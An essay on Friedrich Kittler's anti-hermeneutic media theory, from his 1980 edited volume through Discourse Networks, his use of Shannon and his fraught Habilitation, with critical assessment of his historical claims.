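# Friedrich Kittler's Anti-Hermeneutics: Expelling the Spirit from the Humanities

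## The 1980 book and its argument against spirit, history and Man

Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) was a German literary scholar who became famous as a media theorist. Fliethmann (2011), in *Introduction*, calls him the most important, original and controversial German media theorist of his time. Most of that reputation rests on books he published from 1985 onward. In 1980, as a junior academic in the German department at Freiburg, he edited a paperback called *Austreibung des Geistes aus den Geisteswissenschaften*, roughly "driving the spirit out of the humanities". In an introduction of only a few pages, he describes the history of the humanities as a case of possession and looks to recent French thought for the cure.

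Kittler came from Rochlitz in Saxony. According to Monoskop's *Friedrich Kittler*, his family left East Germany in 1958 in part because his parents wanted their children to have a university education, which they would not get there. In 1963 he enrolled at Freiburg in German, Romance studies and philosophy, and he stayed there as a student and teacher for almost 25 years. *Kittler and the Media* (Winthrop-Young, 2011) divides his career into three stages: literary texts until the early 1980s, then media technologies for about two decades, and finally the letters, numbers and musical notation of ancient Greece. The 1980 volume falls near the end of the first stage.

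The German word *Geist* means "spirit", "mind" and "ghost". *Geisteswissenschaften*, literally "sciences of spirit", is the ordinary German name for the humanities. The name reflects the idea that texts, artworks and whole periods express a single inner source, which a scholar can recover by reading them well. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of that kind of reading. Around 1900 the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey made it the foundation of the humanities. He held that natural scientists explain events, while scholars of culture understand the expressions of lived experience.

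Hans-Georg Gadamer went further in *Truth and Method* (1960). He held that interpretation is the way human beings exist, and that scholars who interpret texts are only doing more carefully what everyone does all the time. David Wellbery, in the foreword to Kittler's *Discourse Networks 1800/1900* (1985), sums up the position as "we cannot but interpret", and derives from it what Gadamer's school called the universality claim of hermeneutics. If the claim holds, no discipline stands outside interpretation, and anyone who attacks hermeneutics is already practising it. Wellbery adds that this vocabulary dominated academic debate in West Germany more than anywhere else. Even the neo-Marxist Jürgen Habermas adopted large parts of it.

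Kittler also drew on structuralist and post-structuralist thought from Paris. Structuralists explained a word, a myth or a marriage rule by its differences from other elements of the same system, without asking what anyone had meant by it. The term post-structuralism usually refers to Michel Foucault, Jacques Lacan, Jacques Derrida, Gilles Deleuze and others who started from structuralism and treated the human subject as a product of language, power or desire rather than their source. They kept more of structuralism than the prefix suggests. Hans Hiebel, in *Der Spätstrukturalismus*, points out that even Derrida, who turns structuralism upside down, still presupposes a great many of its operations and technical terms.

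Foucault supplied the thesis that mattered most to Kittler. In *The Order of Things* (1966) he argued that "Man" is a recent figure of knowledge. People have always existed, but on his account scholars have organised knowledge around a being who is both the knower and the thing known only since the late eighteenth century. They study this being as an object that lives, works and speaks, and also treat it as the source of the conditions under which anyone can know anything. Foucault thought this circular, because findings about human beings are then treated as limits on all knowledge. Since Man had a beginning, he reasoned, it can also end, and he closes the book with the wager that Man could vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". Sutherland and Patsoura (2017), in *Michel Foucault, Friedrich Kittler, and the interminable half-life of "so-called man"*, stress how guarded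 the wager is. Foucault names no cause for the change, and he is betting on the end of a structure of knowledge, not of the individual person. Kittler later dropped much of that caution.

### The volume

The book grew out of lectures given in Freiburg in 1978 and 1979 as part of the Studium Generale, the university's programme of talks for a general audience. Derrida's piece is titled "Title (to be specified)", which led Kittler to wonder aloud whether these were lectures at all. Hinrich Fink-Eitel wrote on Foucault's analysis of power, Dietmar Kamper on the dissolution of personal identity, Winfried Kudszus on literature and schizophrenia, and Herman Lang on subjectivity in psychoanalysis. The American critic Samuel Weber contributed "Tertium datur" ("there is a third"), and Kittler himself "Authorship and Love". The eighth author, Gerhard Kaiser, was the professor whose assistant Kittler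 had been since July 1976, and wrote about mother figures in a picture by Asmus Jacob Carstens.

Kaiser is a surprising contributor to a book meant to drive the spirit out of the humanities. *Unter Aufschreibesystemen*, Hiller's archival study of Kittler's papers, quotes a Freiburg colleague who thought Kaiser's view of literature as another world, with its own standards and values, was one more version of the educated middle class's "realm of spirit". Kittler nevertheless cites Kaiser's essay as evidence that the mother-centred family shows its force in pictures as much as in texts or theories.

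The essays fall into three parts: philosophy, literature and art, and psychoanalysis and psychiatry. Kittler jokes that the division wavers between disciplinary sense and alphabetical nonsense. The plural "programmes" in the subtitle, *Programme des Poststrukturalismus*, is significant.

No translation keeps the title's pun on *Geist*, which means both "spirit" and "ghost". *Austreibung* is the word for casting out demons, and the German title uses *Geist* twice, so that Kittler proposes to exorcise spirit from the sciences of spirit. The English word "humanities" loses the repetition. Slaven Waelti's French translation, *Exorciser l'homme des sciences humaines* (2017), exorcises "man" from the "human sciences", which restores the repetition and brings in Foucault but loses the ghost. Translation also loses a second pun, between *Geistesgeschichte* (the history of spirit) and *Geistergeschichten*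 (ghost stories).

### From Legion to the human sciences

Kittler starts with the fifth chapter of Mark's gospel, in which a man with an unclean spirit lives among the tombs and breaks every chain. When Jesus asks its name, the spirit answers "Legion", because it is many. The spirits beg to stay in the country, and Jesus lets them enter a herd of two thousand pigs, which rush down the slope and drown in the sea. Kittler adds Lucretius on the endless pleasure that pigs take in mud, and Plato's *Parmenides*, where Socrates balks at the idea that even hair and dirt have a Form. All these passages concern things that are many and do not fit under one concept. Kittler reverses the gospel's judgment by treating the one Spirit that replaced the many spirits as the affliction.

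Kittler dates the change to the reform of German schools and universities between 1770 and 1800. Stories, in the plural, gave way to History, which the historian Reinhart Koselleck called a collective singular, meaning one process that contains every particular story. In the same way, the many spirits of dreamers and necromancers gave way to a single Spirit, to which scholars in every branch of learning now appealed. The reformers also inverted the order of the faculties, raising philosophy from the lowest to the highest. The ideal of *Bildung*, or self-cultivation, united them.

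Kittler argues that the One Spirit had to enchant small children too, and that it did so by flattering them with the idea of Man. His example is a 1788 picture alphabet by the educator Joachim Heinrich Campe, in which a pig (*Schwein* in German) stands for the letters "Sch". The pig invites a sheep to roll in the muck and calls it vain when it declines. Kittler remarks that children who read such books become sheep.

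Kittler says that history, spirit and Man had all appeared by 1800, at one stroke or one throw of the dice. He then combines them in pairs, each of which opens a field where nineteenth-century universities could set up professorships. History and spirit give the philosophy of history and the history of literature; spirit and Man give anthropology and the philosophy of language; and Man and history give cultural history and theories of progress.

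Around 1900, at the height of this expansion, three sciences emerged that cut across the humanities rather than extending them. Freud's psychoanalysis, which Kittler dates from the *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), deals with knowledge that people have without knowing that they have it. The concepts of spirit and Man cannot explain such knowledge, since both presuppose a mind that is present to itself. Ferdinand de Saussure's linguistics, in the *Course in General Linguistics* (Kittler gives 1915; it appeared in 1916), deals with differences between sounds that bind all speakers and listeners, whatever they want and however pronunciation drifts. Neither spirit nor history accounts for these differences. Ethnology, for which he cites James Frazer's *Totemism and Exogamy* (1910), studies ways of life that were already dying when gunboats arrived offshore and brought them into history. In terms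 of history and Man, one can say only that these people came too early.

In Kittler's account, these sciences share an interest in rubbish. Freud collected slips of the tongue. Ethnologists studied what colonisers had left behind or ruined. Saussure privately spent years searching old Latin verse for the names of gods scattered among its letters. Kittler argues that there is nothing to understand in such material, and that it must first be put in order, in columns, series or family trees. An element matters because it fits in a puzzle, regardless of what it may mean in someone's world. Patients had deceived themselves if they hoped psychoanalysis would understand them better than their neighbours did, because Freud read them the way one solves a rebus, a picture puzzle whose images stand for syllables.

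This is where Kittler disagrees with hermeneutics, although he never names Gadamer or Dilthey. Gadamer could have replied that an analyst must already have understood what a patient was trying to say to recognise a slip as a slip, and that a rebus, once solved, yields a sentence. Freud did call his main book *The Interpretation of Dreams*. Kittler is still right that listing marriage rules or contrasts between sounds is different work from empathising with an author, but the reply defeats his stronger claim that there is nothing to understand. Wellbery defends Kittler better by arguing that hermeneutics itself began at a particular time and place, in schools and universities. In 1980 Kittler gave that history two paragraphs, and he needed *Discourse Networks* to fill it in.

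### Exclusions among the post-structuralists

Structural order works only inside one uniform field. Freud, Kittler argues, broke this rule in *Totem and Taboo* (1913) by combining material from his neurotic patients with ethnologists' reports on "savages", and arrived at a primal father who belongs to neither. Yet the wish for one discourse that could run through all three sciences never went away. Kittler hyphenates the German word for "impossibility" as *Un-Möglichkeit* so that readers who know French will hear *un*, "one", in it, and the word also comes to mean the impossible possibility of the One. Post-structuralism, he suggests, began when some people decided to face this impossibility by playing the combinatorial game again, with the three sciences as the pieces.

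Nobody manages to combine psychoanalysis, linguistics and ethnology. Lacan joins psychoanalysis to linguistics but leaves out ethnology, because a practising analyst cannot take an outsider's view of how our culture confines or excludes madness. Derrida, who reads Western philosophy from a position partly inside and partly outside it, also leaves out ethnology. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari combine psychoanalytic concepts with an ethnology of savages, barbarians and the civilised, but they openly reject Saussure's linguistics. Foucault studies four centuries of European discourses as if he were a foreigner, but he refuses psychoanalysis, and in his later books he places Freud alongside confessors and inquisitors.

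| Pair of terms | Fields of the humanities between them | Science that takes up what the pair misses | Who leaves that science out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Man | Anthropology, philosophy of language | Psychoanalysis | Foucault |
| Spirit and history | Philosophy of history, literary history | Structural linguistics | Deleuze and Guattari |
| History and Man | Cultural history, theories of progress | Ethnology | Lacan, Derrida |

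The table simplifies the history, though some of its steps have evidence behind them. Koselleck had documented the shift from stories to History, and Kittler cites a standard work on German education for the rise of the philosophers. The trio of sciences comes from Foucault, who ends *The Order of Things* with psychoanalysis, ethnology and linguistics as "counter-sciences" that undo Man. Kittler quotes from those pages. Foucault is therefore both the source of the scheme and one of the items classified in it.

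Kittler added the matching of sciences to pairs, but he gives little argument for it. Freud and Josef Breuer wrote that hysterics "suffer mainly from reminiscences", so psychoanalysis could equally be placed between Man and history. Saussure set aside the individual speaker as firmly as he set aside sound change, so linguistics could be placed opposite Man. Frazer fits worst. Kittler calls the new ethnology unhistorical, but Frazer subtitled his book *A Treatise on Certain Early Forms of Superstition and Society* and ranked peoples by stage of development, which is very close to a theory of progress. Claude Lévi-Strauss would fit the scheme, but he was only two years old in 1910.

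Kittler's exclusions have a similar problem. Derrida spends a whole chapter of *Of Grammatology* (1967) on Lévi-Strauss and the Nambikwara of Brazil. If this isn't ethnology because Derrida is only reading an ethnologist's book, then Foucault does no ethnology either, since he worked only with the European archive and his "foreign gaze" is a metaphor. Kittler applies a looser test to Foucault than to Derrida. He also concedes in a note that Lacan had taken up the question of uniting all three sciences, and in the main text that Deleuze and Guattari can at best claim the linguist Louis Hjelmslev, who was also a structuralist. Hiebel sorts the same people by the discipline each worked in, with Lacan in psychoanalysis, Derrida in philosophy, Foucault in history and the sociology of knowledge, and Deleuze and Guattari in ethnology and cultural theory. His scheme is less interesting but harder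 to fault. However, it doesn't explain why these thinkers disagreed, which Kittler at least tries to do.

Kittler warns against taking the result for a doctrine. The exclusions, he writes, ruin the unity that the word "post-structuralism" suggests, and "Legion" would be a better name. The combinations produce schools and programmes, "but not a programme". First, he takes from *Totem and Taboo* the lesson that a theory uniting the three sciences would have to treat their materials as if they were of one kind. Second, if the humanities fell ill when one Spirit replaced many, as his opening argues, a single post-structuralist theory would be a relapse. His position is consistent, but it means that a reader who finds a box in the table wrongly filled has refuted nothing, because Kittler never offered the table as a theory. It is also odd to explain the absence of unity by a single rule of combination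 that covers two centuries of scholarship. Although Kittler presents the rule as a game of dice, it has the function that a philosophy of history used to have.

Winthrop-Young notes that Kittler soon dropped the word "post-structuralism" and later made fun of it.

### Media without machines

The introduction does not discuss the gramophone or the computer, as Kittler's later books do. Kittler does use the word "media", when he lists the media through which the old ghost stories return: hysterical women, the sad tropics (after Lévi-Strauss's *Tristes Tropiques*) and anagrams in Saturnian verse. He means media in the sense of the séance, go-betweens for voices from elsewhere. An abstract that accompanies the French translation describes the carrying out of negation by computer as a hidden key to the text. Kittler does mention combinatorial mathematics and feedback, but he analyses no device,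 and the abstract attributes his later concerns to this earlier work.

Hiller's archival work supports the sober reading. Information theory comes up in the introduction only as something Deleuze and Guattari had borrowed, and Hiller dates Kittler's real acquaintance with Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded the field, to the first half of 1983. The papers contain one hint of what was coming. On notes for a Freiburg colloquium in the winter of 1976–77, Kittler wrote by hand that Man is an address in the address book of culture, then crossed out "address book" and put "IC", for integrated circuit. He had been building electronics as a hobby for years, but he kept that vocabulary out of the 1980 introduction.

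### "Authorship and Love"

Kittler's own essay in the volume gives a better idea of how he meant to work. It compares two couples. In Dante's *Inferno*, a text acts on two bodies. Paolo and Francesca read about Lancelot's kiss, kiss each other, and read no further that day. Francesca blames the book and whoever wrote it, without naming the writer. In Goethe's *Werther* (1774), two souls recognise each other through an author. Lotte and Werther stand at a window after a thunderstorm, and she lays her hand on his and says one word, the name of the poet Klopstock.

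Kittler asks which rules of reading and writing make each scene possible, where a traditional critic would ask what it says about love. According to the colloquium notes, he told the participants that authorship is a product of particular cultures, not a natural fact about people who write. He pointed to the copyright law codified in 1794, which made a literary text the intellectual property of a genius. Editors could then collect texts as the work of one person's life, and scholars could interpret them as expressions of that person's spirit. On this account, hermeneutics is how people read once law and schooling have led them to look for an author behind the text.

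The essay turns this against Kant, who held that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. In Kittler's version, which Sutherland and Patsoura quote, the author's proper name must be able to accompany speech since the time of Kant and Herder. For Kittler, the self that philosophers took for the ground of experience actually exists in literature, as an effect of signing. He still treats individuals as real. Sutherland and Patsoura also quote his remark that one need neither derive the individual from a concept nor denounce it, "in Marxist fashion", as an ideological illusion, because the individual is the "real correlate" of techniques of power that store data about people and get them to talk. Both positions had defenders in his own department at Freiburg, which Kaiser's party and the historical materialists had been fighting over since 1968.

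Kittler makes checkable claims here, unlike in the table of pairs, and at least one needs correcting. *Werther* appeared twenty years before the law of 1794, so Lotte's "Klopstock" cannot be an effect of that statute. The legislators may only have written down a habit that readers already had. Kittler could instead point to the school reforms, which he dates from 1770, but four years is hardly long enough for new ways of teaching children to read to have shaped a grown woman.

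## From interpreting texts to analysing systems of recording

Kittler tried to supply the missing history of reading and schooling in *Discourse Networks 1800/1900*. He wrote it between December 1979 and the summer of 1982 and submitted it at Freiburg as his *Habilitation*, the second thesis German scholars normally need to become professors. The Munich publisher Fink brought it out in 1985. The German title, *Aufschreibesysteme*, literally "systems of writing down", comes from Daniel Paul Schreber, a judge who published a memoir of his own psychosis in 1903. Schreber believed that mindless beings were recording all his thoughts. Kittler explains in *Unpublished Preface to Discourse Networks* (2016), which he first drafted in 1983, that the term stands for the question "in what place, in whose name, and addressed to whom" people put things on paper. Weinberger quotes part of his definition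 of a discourse network as whatever lets a given culture address, store and process its data. This includes schools, laws and state offices as much as printing presses.

### Three premises

The thesis had no introduction, so readers had to work out its method for themselves. In his foreword to the English translation of Kittler's book, Wellbery finds three premises behind this method: exteriority, mediality and corporeality.

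Exteriority means studying the fact that someone wrote something down at all, and asking why they wrote this and not something else. Kittler gives an example in a later essay, which Niebisch quotes in *Close Writing. Friedrich Kittler und die Digital Humanities*. In Novalis's novel *Heinrich von Ofterdingen*, the young hero enjoys an old miner's talk and is eager to hear more. Interpreters skip such sentences because they contain no ideas. Kittler examines this one because he sees in it how knowledge travelled around 1800, by word of mouth from an old miner to a future poet.

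Mediality means that literature is one way among others of storing, sending and processing data, and that it changes depending on which other media compete with it. Around 1800 books had no competitors, because only print could record a sequence of sights or sounds, and readers learned to see and hear what the words described. Once the phonograph and film could store sounds and images directly, writers no longer had that role. Wellbery adds that every channel carries noise, and that a text is therefore a selection from everything that might have been on the page, including nonsense. A critic who starts from the meaning of the text considers only the result of that selection.

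Corporeality means that culture works by training bodies. Kittler is more interested in the drills that taught people to read, write or keep a promise than in what they intend. He pays most attention to people whom the training damaged, such as Schreber, or the poet Karoline von Günderrode, who killed herself in 1806. Wellbery finds the book's ethics in its compassion for "the body in pain", which is an attractive answer for readers who wonder whose side Kittler is on. But this compassion fits badly with the other premises, because we know about Günderrode's and Schreber's suffering mainly by understanding what they wrote.

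### Faust's translation and the mother's voice

Kittler opens the book with a scene from Goethe's *Faust* in which Faust translates the first verse of John's gospel into German. The Greek has *logos*, which Luther translated as *Wort*, "word". Faust rejects this because he cannot value the word so highly. He considers *Sinn*, "sense" or "meaning", but doubts that sense could have created everything. *Kraft*, "power", does not satisfy him either. Then he announces that the spirit (*Geist*) is helping him, and writes, "In the beginning was the Act."

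Faust starts out in what Kittler calls the Republic of Scholars, the learned world of early modern Europe, whose members quoted, varied and translated authoritative texts. Kittler, as quoted in the seminar notes *Discourse Networks, 1800*, describes it as a network "without producers or consumers, which simply heaves words around". Faust leaves it by making three assumptions: that something lies behind the written word, that his own sincere feeling can reach it, and that he may replace the word once he has found it. No authority checks the result. He finds a pure deed that comes before all language, which Wellbery compares to the free act of the self from which the philosophers after Kant derived everything else. The spirit that helps him is less pure than it looks, because the poodle turns out to be Mephistopheles, with whom Faust soon signs a contract. Kittler gives the contract as much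 weight as the translation because the free interpreter of 1800 was typically a teacher, professor or jurist employed by the state.

Kittler then compares this reading of *Faust* with reading primers. German children had usually learned to read by naming letters and spelling words out. The Bavarian school official Heinrich Stephani (1761–1850) had them learn the sounds instead. He addressed his primer of 1807 to mothers and promised them the pleasure of quickly teaching their own children. The mother pronounced a sound, the child watched her mouth and copied it, and together they went from *ma* to *Mama*, the first sound with a meaning. A child who learned this way heard a loved voice when looking at print. Kittler argues that this remained as an inner voice, so that adults took poems for speech and searched behind the letters for a speaker. According to a comparison quoted in *Discourse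 Networks, 1800*, the mother replaced letters with sounds as Faust replaced words with meanings. In an essay in *The Truth of the Technological World*, Kittler extends the argument to self-knowledge: parents and teachers stored up what children said, and the children learned to interpret their own "development" by the rules of hermeneutics.

Psychoanalytic critics had long treated the longing for mothers in Romantic writing as its hidden meaning. Kittler objects that this only repeats what the Romantics said about themselves. He argues that officials and educators first defined the mother as the origin of language, and poets then celebrated that origin as natural. Wellbery notes that the Prussian legal code of 1794, which gave authors copyright, also required mothers to breastfeed.

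The dates are again a problem. Goethe learned to read in the 1750s and probably wrote the translation scene around 1800, so Stephani's primer of 1807 cannot have shaped it. Kittler could reply that, like Foucault, he is comparing whole systems and what each part does in them, not tracing causes, and that Goethe and Stephani are two places where the same rule appears. That is fair, but it makes the claim more modest. The resemblance between two documents shows that an idea was in circulation, but to show that it trained a generation, one would want to know how many mothers used the method and how their children read afterwards. The reforms themselves are well attested. Gaderer, in *Staatsdienst. Bedingungen der Möglichkeit des Menschseins im Aufschreibesystem um 1800*, observes that scholars before and after Kittler have described the period as one of major change in schooling, administration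 and law.

Kittler concludes from this that hermeneutics is a habit Germans acquired around 1800 and have passed on through schools ever since. Wellbery calls it "a discipline of the body", a trained coordination of eyes, ears and vocal organs. If they are right, Gadamer mistook a product of German schooling for a universal feature of human existence.

Kittler's argument works against the practice of reading a text to hear its author's inner voice, but it is much weaker against interpretation in general. By showing where a habit came from, he removes the argument that it is natural. He does not show that the habit misleads anyone or that people could do without it. Long division is also drilled into children at school, and it still gives correct answers. Earlier history is a problem for him too. Augustine began a manual on interpreting scripture in the 390s, and the theologian Johann Conrad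 Dannhauer used the word *hermeneutica* in a title in 1654. Even a scholar who only moved words around had to understand a passage to know where to quote it.

Kittler can answer that Augustine sought God's meaning, under the guidance of the church, rather than the soul of an individual writer. But that would make his target Friedrich Schleiermacher, the theologian who founded Romantic hermeneutics, whom Gadamer had already criticised for wanting to get inside the author's mind. Wellbery, who is on Kittler's side, admits that the picture of the older Republic of Scholars is "nebulous" and that Kittler leaves out most of the Enlightenment. A claim about a break around 1800 depends on those periods.

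### Shannon's theory of information

The thesis that Kittler submitted does not mention Claude Shannon. Kittler brought him in because the examiners, after a hostile third evaluation, wanted an explanation of his method. In December 1982 they asked Kittler, then a visiting professor at Stanford, for ten to twenty pages. Hiller compared the surviving drafts. Five pages that Kittler typed in America discuss the senders, receivers and administrators of literary texts but do not mention Shannon. The preface he sent to Freiburg on 19 July 1983 promises a plan of the flow of messages "that we call literature", with its positions wired together according to Shannon's scheme. Nine days earlier, he had told his prospective publishers that he had replaced the book's "sentimental" epigraphs with two equations. Kittler later remembered discovering Shannon in a library in Santa Barbara in 1985 or 1986,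 but the drafts show that this date is at least two years too late.

Shannon published his theory in 1948, while working for Bell Telephone Laboratories. In his scheme a source selects a message and a transmitter turns it into a signal. The signal passes through a channel, where noise may damage it, and a receiver turns it back into a message for a destination. How much information this involves depends only on which messages the source could have sent and how likely each one was. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

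H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss yields one bit of information. A machine that picks at random among 26 letters and a space yields log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character. Ordinary prose yields far less, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. By this measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of Goethe. An engineer can transmit either page without knowing what it means.

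Shannon's theory of communication probably appealed to Kittler because it worked, on real telephone lines, without the two things hermeneutics starts with: a mind that means something and another that understands it. The theory also gave him a set of positions without prescribing who or what should fill them. In his later account of the network of 1800, the mother is the source of words, poetry is the channel, and the philosophers who interpret poetry are the destination. A historian can then ask who was allowed to occupy each position and when that changed. Kittler complained that earlier critics who borrowed from information theory had treated Shannon's scheme as timeless.

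Hiller has also found that Kittler had probably seen the diagram long before Stanford. In 1976 he read a book by the sociologist Rolf Ziegler that reprinted it. Ziegler warned that it was careless to apply Shannon's terms to human communication, because human signs nearly always have a meaning and the theory disregards it. Kittler valued the theory because it disregards meaning.

Kittler adopted Shannon's diagram of communication but not his measure of information. He estimates no probabilities, and in the preface he says that technical terms should not formalise literature. He also says that he uses these terms without metaphorical restriction. This is hard to accept, because success on a telephone line means that the destination receives the message the source selected, and no philosopher of 1800 was trying to recover a mother's exact syllables. Kittler had trouble with the diagram too.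 He left out the destination in 1983 and pencilled it into the margin when he revised the preface in 1987. He added a sentence naming Shannon to the main text only in the third edition of 1995. Hiller calls this retrofitting and rejects the common story that German media theory began around 1980 as literary study based on mathematics. The validity of Kittler's history of mothers, primers and officials does not depend on Shannon's theory.

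### Eleven evaluations

The examination continued after the preface. A *Habilitation* usually requires three evaluations. According to Sprenger (2016), in *Academic Networks 1982/2016*, this one required eleven and took two years. The Germanists Gerhard Neumann and Gerhard Kaiser approved the thesis, with misgivings. Hans-Martin Gauger, a Romance philologist, rejected it as "in part, an extra-scientific, and to a large extent an irrational discourse". The committee then consulted five more scholars in the field, four of whom were in favour, and three from outside it, one in favour and two with reservations. In the end, every committee member voted to accept the thesis except Gauger, who still dissented because he feared the precedent.

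Kittler's thesis had many hostile and careful readers, who made specific complaints. The historian Gottfried Schramm called it "eisegesis instead of exegesis", meaning that Kittler read meanings into his texts and then claimed to have found them there. The Germanist Wolfram Mauser repeatedly found contradictions between the historical evidence and Kittler's account of it. He also used Kittler's electrical vocabulary against him, saying that Kittler had wired together circuits of unequal strength, and that if nothing had blown, perhaps no current was flowing. Kaiser thought the thesis contradicted itself, because if hermeneutics is part of the delusion it claims to study, it is unclear on what basis Kittler can ask a faculty of interpreters to recognise his own book as scholarship.

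Manfred Schneider, a Germanist who had recently left Freiburg for Bochum, replied to Gauger's report in fifty points. He called the report a parody of rational engagement and argued that Gauger was applying the wrong standard. Evidence, he wrote, is "a persuasive effect" that depends on the conventions of a discourse, and Kittler was entitled to rely on it without claiming truth. This is a poor defence, because by that standard Gauger, who followed other conventions and remained unpersuaded, made no mistake either. It also does not suit the book, which depends on matters of historical fact, such as whether Stephani taught mothers the phonetic method. The philosopher Rainer Marten, by contrast, praised Kittler's "historical-inductive method". That is the better ground for defending him, but it requires him to get the history right. Sprenger, who admires Kittler, concedes that many of the criticisms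 are sound and notes that the preface answers the theoretical objections but not the historical ones.

The committee was more candid than Schneider. It acknowledged the criticisms, noted that most of its members were hermeneutic scholars, and accepted the thesis, saying the discipline needed "disruptive work". That was probably the right decision, but it does not establish that Kittler's account of 1800 was correct.

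Schramm's charge leads to a wider objection, that Kittler himself interprets throughout. He treats the scene in Faust's study as the end of the Republic of Scholars, though Goethe never says this. Wellbery replies that Kittler reads literally and looks for nothing beneath the surface. This is plausible for a primer, which is a set of instructions, but a scene from a play that stands for a whole epoch is a symbol, and choosing it is an act of interpretation. A better reply would be that if interpretation is a learned technique, Kittler can use it like any other while explaining where it came from, without contradicting himself. He would only have to stop suggesting that he has left interpretation behind, which would mean dropping much of the talk of exorcism.

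One of the evaluators, the philosopher Manfred Frank, had worked out a rival position. In *The Individual Universal* (1977) he argued that Schleiermacher had anticipated Derrida. Schleiermacher held that every utterance belongs both to a shared language and to the person who speaks. The rules of the language cannot determine how someone will apply them on a new occasion, so a reader has to guess and can never be certain the guess is right. Derrida likewise denies that any code fixes what a sign will mean when someone repeats it. Frank concludes, as Derrida would not, that if the language does not determine the new meaning, an individual must be supplying it.

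Wellbery dismisses this as an "ameliorative appropriation", a way of making Derrida harmless, and Frank does hold on to the individual whom the post-structuralists wanted to dissolve. But Frank's argument does not depend on what happened in nurseries around 1800, so Kittler's genealogy does not refute it. Analysing the recording system can show who was in a position to translate John's gospel, but not how Faust got from "power" to "act". Frank nevertheless wrote that future literary scholars could not ignore the ideas in Kittler's thesis.

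### Programming as a third skill

Kittler thought that literary scholars needed different training. In an essay on Derrida's teaching, which Niebisch quotes, he says that their discipline might survive if its members learned to program texts as a third elementary technique, alongside reading and writing. Using Microsoft Word 5.0 without mistakes would not count. Koch and Koehler (2013), in *Das kulturtechnische Apriori Friedrich Kittlers*, trace his term "cultural techniques" to schoolteaching, where it covered reading, writing and arithmetic. Kittler wanted students of culture to know some mathematics too.

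Kittler became a professor in Berlin in 1993 and regularly taught an introductory seminar there on graphics programming under Unix. Its participants worked on a card-index database, handwriting recognition software, and algorithms to write prose in the style of Heidegger. Kittler's own main program, which rendered images by calculating how light spreads through a scene, ran to more than 4,200 lines with almost no explanatory comments. He also had a political reason for this work. In a 1997 essay, he pointed out that universities had produced or nurtured much of modern computing, from Unix to Stanford's processor designs, and warned them against letting companies monopolise knowledge that ought to circulate freely.

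Markus Krajewski, who wrote the card-index database, has described the Berlin experiments as an early form of the digital humanities, the use of computers to edit, map and analyse cultural material. Niebisch disagrees, with good reason. Digital humanists typically use the computer to answer questions about literature by searching more books than anyone could read. Kittler used it as a model of what literature is, and wrote programs to understand the machine. He almost never ran them on a text, which is a pity, because a large collection of digitised primers, letters and novels would be a good place to test his claim about 1800. He even did some routine computer work by hand. In one file among his papers, he typed out a standard set of computer characters that a short program would have produced much faster.

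## The human being as an effect of media

The first half of *Discourse Networks* explains how German schools gave readers an inner voice. In the second half, on the network of 1900, and again in *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1997; German original 1986), Kittler describes how three machines took that inner world apart. He concludes that the human being as the humanities picture it, a unified self that produces meaning from within, was a by-product of the time when writing had no rival media. By "so-called Man" he means this picture of human beings; he does not deny that people exist.

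### One store, then three

Kittler argues that until the 1870s, Europeans could record events that unfold in time only by writing texts or musical scores. Both encode events in a small set of signs, such as twenty-six letters or seven notes, and whatever has no sign is lost. The Book of Exodus preserves the law that God wrote on stone tablets, but it only describes the thunder and trumpet that accompanied it.

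Readers who had learned to read silently and without effort imagined the sights and sounds that the page lacked. Novalis wrote that words unfold a visible world within anyone who reads in the right way. Friedrich Schlegel thought that people believe they hear what they are merely reading. The book thus served as both film and phonograph record, but only in the reader's imagination. Schools also drilled children in connected, flowing handwriting, and people took the unbroken line of ink for the outward form of an individual. Sounds, images and words seemed to belong together inside a person, and educated people called the bond between them soul or spirit. In Kittler's view, they belonged together because they had all come through one channel, writing.

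Hans Malling Hansen in Copenhagen and Christopher Sholes in Milwaukee developed typewriters in the 1860s. Edison presented the phonograph in December 1877, and film followed in the 1890s. Each machine handled one kind of data. A phonograph stores a cough as readily as a word. The musicologist Erich von Hornbostel suggested recording music that sounded chaotic to European ears and replaying it slowly enough to pick out single notes and write them down. Film stores movement. A typewriter prints letters from a fixed keyboard, separated by spaces and without any trace of the typist's hand, so readers have less reason to imagine a person behind the page.

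Kittler matches the machines with Lacan's three orders of psychic life. The typewriter corresponds to the symbolic, the order of signs and their rules. Film corresponds to the imaginary, the image of a whole self that an infant first sees in a mirror, because film too makes a continuous body out of pieces. The phonograph corresponds to the real, which escapes both other orders, because a phonograph records the noises of the throat before they become language. Kittler suggests that Lacan's theory may be merely a historical effect of this division of labour among machines.

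To build such devices, inventors had to know how eyes, ears and brains work. "So-called Man is split up into physiology and information technology", Kittler writes. Physiologists took over the body, and engineers took over the storing and processing of signs, which people had taken for mind. In a later passage, which Sutherland and Patsoura quote, he argues against Kant that the "I think" had presumably accompanied only people's reading, and that it split into subroutines that physiologists could locate in the brain and engineers could rebuild.

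Kittler's account of the machines is sound, but he needs much more argument to get from how people store data to what a self is. Kant argued that thoughts must belong to one thinker before anyone can combine them in a judgment. This applies to an illiterate farmer as much as to Novalis. It also applies to someone at a silent film who experiences the picture and the piano as parts of one evening, so recording sights and sounds separately doesn't mean that people experience them separately. Kittler has a better case against the Romantic belief that the sights and sounds readers found within themselves came from a spirit they shared with the author. Even here, his main evidence comes from writers who were recommending a way of reading. He is less certain about ordinary readers, saying only that those who killed themselves after reading *Werther* "may well have" seen its hero before them.

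### Foucault's libraries

Foucault used the term "historical a priori" for the rules governing what can count as knowledge in a given period. For Kant, the a priori comes before experience and makes it possible, but Foucault's version changes over time. Kittler replaced it with a technical a priori, claiming that the media of a period determine in advance what people can say, think and know.

Kittler thought Foucault had missed this because Foucault worked in libraries. Medical prescriptions, court judgments and military orders had once travelled by different routes, to different people and with different degrees of secrecy, but Foucault found them all as catalogued paper. Kittler calls his archive "the entropy of a post office". Since authorities issued their orders in writing and libraries kept the writing, Foucault was bound to find that all power comes from archives and returns to them.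 Kittler adds that Foucault's method doesn't extend to other media, because "discourse analysis cannot be applied to sound archives or towers of film rolls".

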